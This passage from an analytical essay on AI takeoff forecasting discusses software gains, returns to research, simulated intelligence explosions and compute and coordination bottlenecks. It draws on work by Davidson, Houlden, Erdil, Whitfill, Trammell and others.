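A traveller who arrived before the takeoff with a fiftyfold software gain would bring it forward without shortening it. Davidson mentions a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP that developers had completed by 2023. The gain would raise its effective compute to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, still far below the 10^32 needed for 20 per cent automation. A billionfold gain, equivalent to almost twenty years of progress at a factor of 3 a year, would raise it to 3 × 10^33. AI would then pass the 20 per cent threshold at once but, if Davidson's best guesses are right, would still need about 330 times more effective compute for full automation.

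Most savings in training compute have no effect until someone trains a new model. If a run normally takes three months, the traveller could stop after one and accept a third of the effective compute, about 17 times the previous level instead of 50 times. Other software improvements apply to existing models. Davidson pointed out that fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, often takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Better prompts and tools often require no retraining. In a particular field, one such improvement can help more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and sometimes more than a twentyfold one. If late gains are like this, a takeoff could advance in weeks without waiting for the next training run.

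### Unused hardware

A sudden software gain has a larger effect on the takeoff if chips have been accumulating while developers lacked the software to use them well. In two hypothetical histories, physical compute grows by a factor of 4 each year for eight years. Software improves by a factor of 3 each year in the first history, while in the second it does not improve until the end of the eighth year, when someone discovers the whole 6,561-fold gain at once.

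Effective compute ends at the same level in both histories. Suppose this level is just enough for full automation, and a ten-thousandth of it is enough for 20 per cent automation. Full automation then arrives on the same date in both, but the takeoff lasts 3.7 years with steady software progress and less than four months with the late discovery.

SAT solvers show how this could happen. If nobody had improved on Grasp before MapleSat19 appeared, MapleSat19 would have seemed a minor advance when run on 1999 computers and an enormous one when run on 2019 computers.

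Developers can also scale up the largest training run by giving it more of the chips already in use. Davidson estimated in 2023 that they could raise that run's share of the world's AI computation by three or four orders of magnitude, but he expected this to fall to one or two by 2030. Raising the share matters most when the gap is small. If the gap is two orders of magnitude and a larger share covers one of them, developers can cross it in only two or three years, even without help from AI. Most of the simulated takeoffs that lasted less than a year either combined a small gap with plenty of room to raise the share or began when AI was already doing much of the research.

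After training a model, developers can use the same chips to run it. Davidson assumed that running one human-level system would take 10^16 operations a second with 2020 software. If a training run of 10^36 FLOP lasted four months, or about ten million seconds, the same chips could run about ten trillion copies. Developers could also run a weaker model for longer on each problem. In one OpenAI experiment, generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Davidson thought that using more compute to run models in this way could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. Including this effect made his best-guess date about five years earlier.

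Early software gains can make the takeoff smoother because they let developers sell useful systems sooner and buy chips with the revenue, so less hardware lies idle when AI reaches the next threshold. Partly capable AI also has more years to affect the economy and speed up research. Davidson concluded that if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap between that and the compute needed for partial automation means a slower takeoff but earlier full automation, because AI that can help with research appears sooner.

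This conclusion holds only if everything else in the model stays the same, which may be unrealistic. If companies struggle to fit AI into their work, the takeoff will be slower, but AI will also contribute less to research along the way, so full automation could come later, not earlier.

Early gains can also make the takeoff faster. If software improves so much that full automation needs little compute, developers may reach the first threshold while using only a small share of the world's chips, and then expand very quickly. This is one reason Davidson's estimate of the takeoff's length fell when he lowered the compute requirement. Early gains smooth the takeoff only if developers use up the spare hardware as they go.

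So far, language models seem closer to the smooth case. Software and compute have improved together since 2020, and developers have built new data centres to run the models they already have. But a different and much more efficient kind of AI, such as the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, could also run on those data centres. If it needs as little hardware as he thinks, the world already has enough chips for an enormous number of copies. Gradual progress in language models would then have made the later takeoff faster.

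### Can one number stand for ability?

The formula and both reports treat ability as a single quantity that rises with effective compute, but actual systems are better at some things than others. Davidson notes that language models looked likely to need about four orders of magnitude more compute to master some tests than others, and real jobs vary more than tests do. The brain comparison does not account for this variation. AI might automate 20 per cent of tasks through its speed and memory while remaining much further from automating the rest than any difference between human brains would suggest.

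The model also leaves out training data. Davidson acknowledges that the takeoff could be slower if good data or practice environments take a long time to produce, and faster if developers can produce them quickly. The omission is serious if Anson Ho is right that better data accounts for most software progress. Developers can buy more chips for any purpose, but they can't get good examples of law or plumbing by making more examples of mathematics.

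Scale-dependent gains complicate the conversion because the same software is worth a different factor at each level of compute. A requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 software describes a training run more than ten orders of magnitude larger than any completed when Davidson wrote. Nobody knows whether systems trained with 2020 software would keep improving up to that scale. If they would not, as Kosoy suspected, the requirement has no definite value, and neither does the number of years until developers reach it.

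Yudkowsky's objection goes further, because he expected a new kind of AI that would make the old unit useless. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that Cotra's argument doesn't depend on modern deep learning or rule out a change of paradigm. That is a fair defence of her arrival date, since a better method could only lower the compute required, but a weaker defence of a takeoff estimate, because one discovery could carry AI across the whole gap. Davidson, however, gave only about a 6 per cent probability to a jump around human level worth more than ten years of progress.

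Alexander judged in early 2026 that no such change had happened. He saw two bends in AI progress, one around 2010, when training runs began to grow faster, and one around 2024, when models learned to use more compute while answering. The later bend did not fit Cotra's measure, but he thought it was too small to invalidate a forecast spanning twelve orders of magnitude. Six years of fairly regular progress are evidence that effective compute is a rough guide to language models, but they provide little evidence about whether the next four orders of magnitude will automate the rest of human work.

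Forecasters still use this measure because they lack a better one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that GATE, a later economic model from Epoch AI, uses the same method to set the compute requirement and a similar gap between 20 per cent and full automation. Epoch AI says GATE is the most complete model of its kind it knows of, but that the equations still need to be calibrated against real data.

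A single measure of ability also leaves out how soon people put AI to work. In Davidson's simulations, world output had a median doubling time of 8.4 years when full automation was five years away. This fell to 2.4 years when it was two years away and 0.7 years when it was one year away. Interpolating between these figures suggests that output would complete a four-year doubling only about nine months before it completed a one-year doubling. The takeoff would only just count as slow by the definition in Yudkowsky's essay, and there would be little warning before the fastest growth. The model leaves out delays in adopting AI, so actual output would probably rise later. If those delays lasted until AI could do nearly everything, most of the economic change could come after the takeoff in ability was over.

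## Could automated research deliver decades of progress in a few years?

The closest real equivalent of Christiano's time traveller is a company whose AI systems do all of its AI research. If that research stayed eight times as fast as today's, twenty years of software progress would take two and a half years. The pace would probably change, because better software would speed up the research while using up the easier ideas would slow it down.

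In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used to train a leading model of early 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. At first, these copies could do the work of far fewer experts. If an AI system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

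### When progress feeds on itself

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two forces with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in theory an infinite number of doublings fit into eight months. The pace stays constant only if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

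Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, work with the general version, a growth law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. If S is the level of software and L is the amount of research labour,

growth rate of S = c × L^a × S^(−b)

The exponent a measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and c is a constant.

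When AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour rises in step with software, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research. Putting S in place of L gives

growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long. Progress accelerates if a is larger than b, meaning r = a/b is above 1. This ratio is the return to software research, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

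If a = 1, then an r of 1.2 gives a b of 0.83, and each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. With the same a, an r of 0.7 gives a b of 1.43, and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long.

The next table applies the law to the time traveller's twenty years. It assumes that human researchers improve software by a factor of 3 a year, so twenty years of progress is about 32 doublings. It also assumes that automation at first makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 29 days.

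| r | Time for twenty years of progress if a = 1 | Time if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 2,800 years | 13 years |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.0 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 8.5 months | 18 months |
| 3.0 | 2.6 months | 7 months |

A small difference in r around 1 has a very large effect when a is 1. When a is 0.3, extra researchers add much less to the pace of progress, so it accelerates or slows down more gradually.

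Even a fizzle would begin with a burst of progress. In the top row with a = 1, the first year brings about three and a half years' worth of software progress. Forethought describes a similar case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this roughly to AI's recent yearly gains from chips, spending and software combined. The burst would also come when AI could already do the work of its own developers.

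The growth in the lower rows can't continue indefinitely, because if r stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. Instead, r must fall towards zero as software approaches whatever limit exists on its efficiency.

### What research effort buys in chess

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano asks how easy it is to improve software. The factor of 50 only partly answers this, because r also depends on how much work went into the improvement. Matches between old and new programs don't measure that work, so they can't determine r. To achieve a fiftyfold saving, chess programmers would have needed to increase their cumulative effort sevenfold if r were 2, but about 110-fold if r were 0.83.

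Erdil and colleagues estimated r for Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records. The estimate used 255 measurements of the program's strength from 2013 to 2024 and the daily number of tests on Fishtest, the network of computers where developers try out proposed changes. The researchers counted each gain of 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. The simplest estimate of r divides the first rate by the second, which gives 2.4. This method works only once research effort and software have settled into steady exponential growth. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the growth law to the records, allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. This lowered the estimate of r to 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold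 of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away, so the chess data are weak evidence against acceleration.

The number of tests is an odd measure of research labour, because tests use computer time while the ideas come from people. The chess estimate is therefore closer to a return on experiments than a return on thinking. The difference matters in an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, where the supply of ideas could grow a thousandfold while the capacity to test them hardly grew. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that causation may also run the other way, if developers run more tests when they have promising ideas.

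Their conversion from Elo to efficiency is also uncertain because it assumes that each doubling of compute adds the same number of Elo points at every level of play. In hippke's experiments, halving compute lowered Stockfish 8's rating by anywhere from 14 to 335 points. If each doubling added fewer points as Stockfish improved, a gain of 99 points late in the record was equivalent to more than one doubling. In that case, software progress slowed less than the data suggest, and r would be higher.

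For other fields, Erdil and colleagues had much less data, so they combined an average rate of software progress with a count of the people who had published papers on each subject.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | researchers |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | tests |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 (90%) | authors |
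| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90%) | authors |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 (90%) | authors |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 (90%) | authors |

The central estimate is above 1 in all four fields measured, but the whole 90 per cent range is above 1 only for SAT.

The SAT figure is probably too high. Erdil and colleagues combined Moore's law with Fichte and colleagues' finding that software had mattered at least as much as hardware, and concluded that solvers had doubled in efficiency every two years. The chip speeds in the Fichte experiment suggest that solvers became only 26 to 56 times more efficient over twenty years, which is a doubling every 3.4 to 4.3 years. Dividing growth rates as before then gives an r of 2.0 to 2.4 instead of 4.2. This is still well above 1, so the correction does not change the direction of the evidence.

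The number of authors is also only a rough measure of research effort. It is reasonable to count only the people working on the best programs, or everyone in the wider field. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in effort means a lower estimate of r. Even with 66 years of data on the US economy, Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

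Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate the most weight because the chess data are the best. It also notes that the threshold of 1 fully applies only when S measures how efficiently a system runs, since that determines how many AI researchers can run on the chips. The image recognition data instead measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs. Epoch AI found it very plausible that r is above 1 in software, but did not consider the data strong evidence for acceleration by software alone.

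### From image recognition to AI research

Forecasters who want to estimate r for AI research therefore have to start from another field and adjust. In their work for Forethought, Eth and Davidson started mostly from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. Better training methods can make a system more capable as well as cheaper, and they combine with later improvements such as fine-tuning. Eth and Davidson thought each of these effects might raise r by up to a factor of two, which gave them a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, and automated researchers in this scenario would not.

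Davidson and Houlden made similar adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, tools and other gains after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

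The final estimate of r is close enough to 1 that changing a single step could change the conclusion. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden chose a multiplier of 2, based on estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, a multiplier of 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, at which progress neither speeds up nor slows down, and a multiplier of 2.5 gives 1.5. To allow for such errors, they let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of nearly 60 per cent that progress accelerates at first.

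Davidson and Houlden lowered r from 3 to 1.7 to remove progress that depended on bigger machines. They multiplied it by 9/16, the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double. Epoch AI had found 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown, who held performance fixed at AlexNet's level, found 16 months. That correction may be too small for language models, because Gundlach and colleagues traced 91 per cent of the gain since the LSTM to two changes whose value grows with scale.

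Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models directly. When they used published papers as the measure of effort, the central estimate was higher than the one for image recognition. They then tried OpenAI's own staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. On a continuously compounded basis, its compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while software efficiency grew at 1.1. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight, since it took roughly that share of the research budget:

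r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Both measures leave out some of the relevant research effort. A count of papers on language excludes work on image recognition that produced ideas language models also use, and OpenAI's payroll excludes the academics whose work OpenAI draws on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

The largest disagreement is about what happens when the supply of chips stops growing. Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates of r by three to allow for a fixed supply of compute, which puts all of them below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for the shortage of experiments. The historical data can support almost any view about acceleration, depending on which correction is closer to the truth.

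Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the growth law applies at all. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but here the research workforce would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the law allows any amount of progress in five minutes if enough researchers work at once. They recommend experiments instead, including one to measure how much recent software progress came from better data. If most of it did, as Ho suspects, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

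### Twenty years in one

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after full automation. They define this as the point when AI can replace each researcher in a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The simulation holds the number of chips fixed and assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe.

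In their calculations, 900 times the labour, from 30 times as many researchers each thinking 30 times as fast, makes research only about 15 times faster. The extra researchers raise the pace by a factor of 2.8, because they partly duplicate one another's work and have to share the same computers. Faster thinking multiplies it by another 5.5. In a survey, five AI researchers' estimates of the overall effect implied that software progress would be 10 times faster, while their estimates for each source of improvement implied 28 times.

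Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, lower than most of these estimates. They reasoned that weaker AI systems would already have sped up research by then and made many of the easiest improvements.

They express their results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, and they assume that half of that progress came from better software and half from more compute. Ten years of overall progress achieved through software alone therefore equals the time traveller's twenty years of software progress.

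| Overall AI progress | Equivalent in software progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 years | 6 years | 57% | 41% |
| at least 10 years | 20 years | 18% | 12% |

The automated company matches the time traveller within a year in somewhat less than one in five simulations. In most of these, it does so within four months because progress accelerates sharply.

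In a typical simulation, with the median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. A year at the initial eightfold speed-up would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress, which is enough to meet the three-year mark in the table without any further acceleration. The initial jump in research speed therefore matters more to the central forecast than whether r is slightly above or below 1. If automation speeds up research only twofold, overall progress would probably stay close to its ordinary pace for most of that year, even if r is 1.2.

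There may not be twenty years of software progress left to make. Davidson and Houlden put the limit on further software improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which equals 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, or 12 to 32 years of software progress. They treat every value in that range as equally likely, so in 40 per cent of their simulations the AI systems run out of improvements before making twenty years' worth. In about three in ten of the remaining simulations, the AI systems make twenty years of progress within a year.

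Two changes to the model had little effect on its main result. In one, the company has to train new systems from scratch, and uses part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs so that training doesn't hold up progress. In the other, AI gradually speeds up research over five years before fully automating it. Both versions leave the distance to the limits and the value of r as uncertain as before, so their agreement shows that the result isn't sensitive to these two modeling choices but does little to show that the forecast is correct.

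Davidson and Houlden describe their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and place it between two more extreme views. They report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of software progress. Yudkowsky argued in 2013, partly from the history of chess programs, that one could last "months or years, or days or seconds". Davidson and Houlden estimate that achieving thirty years of overall progress in a single year would require either improving efficiency by another 30 orders of magnitude or finding a completely new approach to AI.

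### The AI Futures forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast faster progress in the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They estimated how long human researchers would take to get from one level of AI to the next without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up the work at each level, relying less on estimates of r. They put the speed-up at 5 times for an AI that matches the best human programmers, and at 417 times for one that matches the best AI researchers and is as numerous and fast as Davidson and Houlden's automated workforce.

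Their median forecast was eight months from the superhuman programmer to an AI researcher far better than any human, and five more months to superintelligence in every kind of mental work. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first stage equals about six years of overall progress and the second perhaps four. The total, about ten years of progress in 13 months, is near the fastest fifth of Davidson and Houlden's simulations. The conversion is rough because it depends on how much better than people each level of AI has to be.

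This method avoids the weak data on r, but it relies instead on judgements about how long people would take, without AI help, to build things that nobody has built. Errors in those judgements affect the forecast directly, so if human researchers would need twice as long at every stage as Kokotajlo and Lifland think, and the speed-ups stayed the same, the takeoff would also last twice as long.

The AI Futures Project, where both men work, has since published a new model of timelines and takeoff and plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They define this milestone as when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI.

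Earlier full automation could make acceleration more likely, though it would not shorten a takeoff by itself. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by about 0.1 a year until 2030 as researchers use up the easier ideas. If full automation arrived a year and a half or so earlier than they expected, r would be roughly 0.15 higher at that point, raising the median value of r in their model from 1.2 to about 1.35.

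### What a year of progress buys

Years of progress and orders of magnitude don't measure what an AI system could do. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would still accomplish little, as Ho and Whitfill point out, but a few systems slightly better than the best human researchers might accomplish a great deal. Davidson and Houlden note that three years of overall progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and about three more led to o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. An automated company that made three years of progress in one year would make a jump of that size, but starting from systems that already matched human experts at AI research.

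Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tried to quantify such steps. Developers can use better software to run more copies of a system, make each copy think faster or make it more capable, and he guessed at a plausible mixture of the three. According to Davidson and Houlden, he estimated that a million times more effective compute would allow about 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. Each copy would also become more capable, by an amount equivalent to a 100-million-fold improvement in rank within a profession.

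Moving from the 1,000th best researcher in the world to the best is an improvement of three orders of magnitude in rank. For a system that already surpasses everyone, the measure continues with imaginary steps of the same size. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so his estimate can be restated in years of overall progress:

| Overall progress | More copies | Faster thinking | Improvement in rank |
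|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times | 1.3 times | 20 times |
| 3 years | 30 times | 2 times | 10,000 times |
| 6 years | 1,000 times | 4 times | 100 million times |
| 10 years | 100,000 times | 10 times | 20 trillion times |

Davidson and Houlden apply the six-year row to a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. They suppose that the typical technical employee of a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world. The gap between the new systems and the best human would then be nearly three times the gap between the best human and that employee.

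Greenblatt suspects that rank understates progress beyond the human range, so he prefers to measure ability in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far someone is from the average. On several examinations, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation of human scores, and he estimates that it had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. He guesses that each tenfold increase after full automation would be worth about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, a millionfold increase would add about seven, while the best person in a profession of two million is about five above the median. The increase in the ten-year row, which corresponds to twenty years of software progress, would add about twelve.

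These figures extrapolate a pattern among people and current models far beyond anything that exists. A chess program's rating can keep rising after it passes every human, because programs can play each other and the results show how much stronger the newer one is. Research has no such contest, so an AI researcher that far above the human range would have to be judged by its discoveries, and nobody knows how many more discoveries each additional standard deviation would bring.

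## Would a shortage of compute hold automated research back?

Christiano's time traveller arrives with finished software, but automated researchers would have to find that software by trial and error, and every trial uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments, including training runs that never led directly to a public product. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher could run only a thousandth as many experiments.

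Progress could therefore stall if the company lacks the compute to test ideas, lacks training runs large enough to benefit from them, or can't divide the work among so many researchers.

### Replacing experiments with thought

Extra researchers might design experiments more carefully, choose better ideas to test and learn more from small runs, or they might only add to the list of ideas waiting for the same chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits output.

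In a simple case, research effort depends equally on compute for experiments, K, and research labour, L:

research effort = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Both inputs start at 1, so research effort also starts at 1. The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute does not.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 |
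| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding any number of researchers can at most double the research effort if σ is 0.5, and has no effect if σ is 0.

The value of σ also changes how large r, the return to software research, must be for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of the research budget. Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates of r by three, which corresponds to a labour share of a third. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If that were true, a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which seems unlikely.

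In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more compute for each employee. A stronger response implies that compute and labor can more easily replace each other. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

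Two versions of the model gave opposite results. The simpler version assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful to research however large the company's models have become, and its estimate of σ is 2.58. The other version measures research compute only by the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Chips became cheaper over the decade, but those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive. This version's estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates correspond to the top and bottom rows of the table, so with a thousand times the labour, research would go either 330 times as fast or no faster, before allowing for duplicated work.

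The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of the company's training compute. That figure came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio was the same throughout the data, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

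Whitfill and Wu say that their results hold up qualitatively in every check they tried. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate from the simpler, more optimistic model fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. So even this model is not reliable evidence that labour can replace compute.

### Cheaper experiments

Better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need, and Forethought points out that algorithmic improvements have done this in the past. If a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments, research effort rises tenfold in every row of the table, whatever the value of σ, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

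This reply works for experiments of a fixed size. It works less well if researchers have to test their ideas near the frontier, because the company will use the same efficiency gains to train a better model. The experiments then have to grow with that model, so the company can run no more of them than before. The compute needed for each experiment may also fall more slowly than the compute needed to run each AI researcher. If so, experiments would limit the pace of research when σ is low.

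The effect of a compute shortage depends heavily on how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small runs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can rely on experiments a thousandth the size of its largest training run can do a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change their conclusion, but if AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions, they could learn more every year from the same chips.

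Ho and Whitfill's call for experiments, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applies here too, and a later paper by Whitfill, Cunningham and colleagues describes a direct test. A laboratory would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, Whitfill and his colleagues suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI agents. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would help far more than doubling either one, labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other.

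In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 per cent in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, which is limited evidence that compute was scarce, but it does not show how much faster they would have made discoveries with more compute.

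### Waiting for larger machines

A company could find excellent algorithms and still be unable to benefit from them, because some gains appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models of capability, C. A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100 and researchers raise A from 10 to 10,000. In the first model, capability rises a thousandfold, from 1,000 to 1 million. In the second, it rises only to 10,000, because raising A above 100 has no effect until the company gets more compute. If T then grows to 1,000, capability rises to 1 million, a hundredfold gain from a tenfold increase in compute, because the algorithms to use it were already there.

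In the second model, automated research could make discoveries that need far more compute than is available. They wouldn't improve AI much until new chips arrived. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. If a company's largest training run grew at that rate, software that needed ten times as much compute would have to wait about two years.

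More capable AI could bring in revenue to buy more chips sooner, but new data centres would still need electricity and permission to build. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Spending revenue on chips adds to progress more slowly than the feedback within software does, but it means that a real company's compute would probably not stay fixed for long.

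The second model is an extreme case. A good reply to it is that researchers may have found algorithms that work best on large machines because their machines kept getting larger. They had little reason to look for methods that would be useful only on machines nobody could build, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, human or automated researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that work in smaller runs, as academics already do.

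The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to match GPT-2 in the shortest possible time, gives this reply some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that software improves by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Yet the training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2019. People who deliberately work on small models seem to find improvements that help small models.

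Some of those improvements also work in large models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the speedrun's contributions by originality. It classed the Muon optimiser, a new rule for adjusting a model during training, as a breakthrough. Developers later used Muon in much larger models, including Kimi K2. But METR classed other contributions as adaptations of existing work, so the contest does not show what contestants could have found without research elsewhere.

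Results from small models can also fail to carry over to larger ones. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open problem of how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so someone still had to find out what would work at that size.

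Models of takeoff often leave these limits out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, covers only when AI labour can replace human labour, and explicitly leaves out how a lack of compute for training or experiments could prevent an explosion. Davidson and Houlden allow for both limits when they lower r, but they had no measurement of how well research would adapt.

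### Dividing the work

Even with unlimited chips, a company might struggle to use a million researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more efficiently. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next.

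The standard growth law allows for duplicated work, but it assumes that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He proposes that useful research effort depends on the number of researchers or the number that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. He calls these tools, such as software that lets teams of AI agents share a project, parallelization technology.

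Two things limit how far AI research can be divided. Some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not make each run finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell notes that researchers cannot get around these limits by trying every possible model, because just storing all the possible versions of a 10-trillion-parameter model would take an impossibly large structure.

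His argument changes the forecast only if the number of researchers grows faster than the ability to coordinate them. Suppose a = 1 and r = 1.2 in the growth law, so that each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers and takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. The result changes if each doubling raises the number who can usefully work together by a smaller factor:

| Growth in useful researchers per doubling of software | Time for the next doubling, relative to the last |
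|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 1.9 | 0.94 |
| 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.19 |

Progress still accelerates in the second row, but more slowly. In the third row it continues at a constant pace, and in the last it slows down. These growth factors are invented, and Trammell says hardly anyone has studied the real ones. He believes coordination has usually improved fast enough for the number of researchers to matter more. But automation could increase that number far faster than anything has before.

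AI systems should be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything existing copies know and can share code and results without years of training. Trammell agrees that this could bring a large one-time gain, but he does not think it would remove the limit. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

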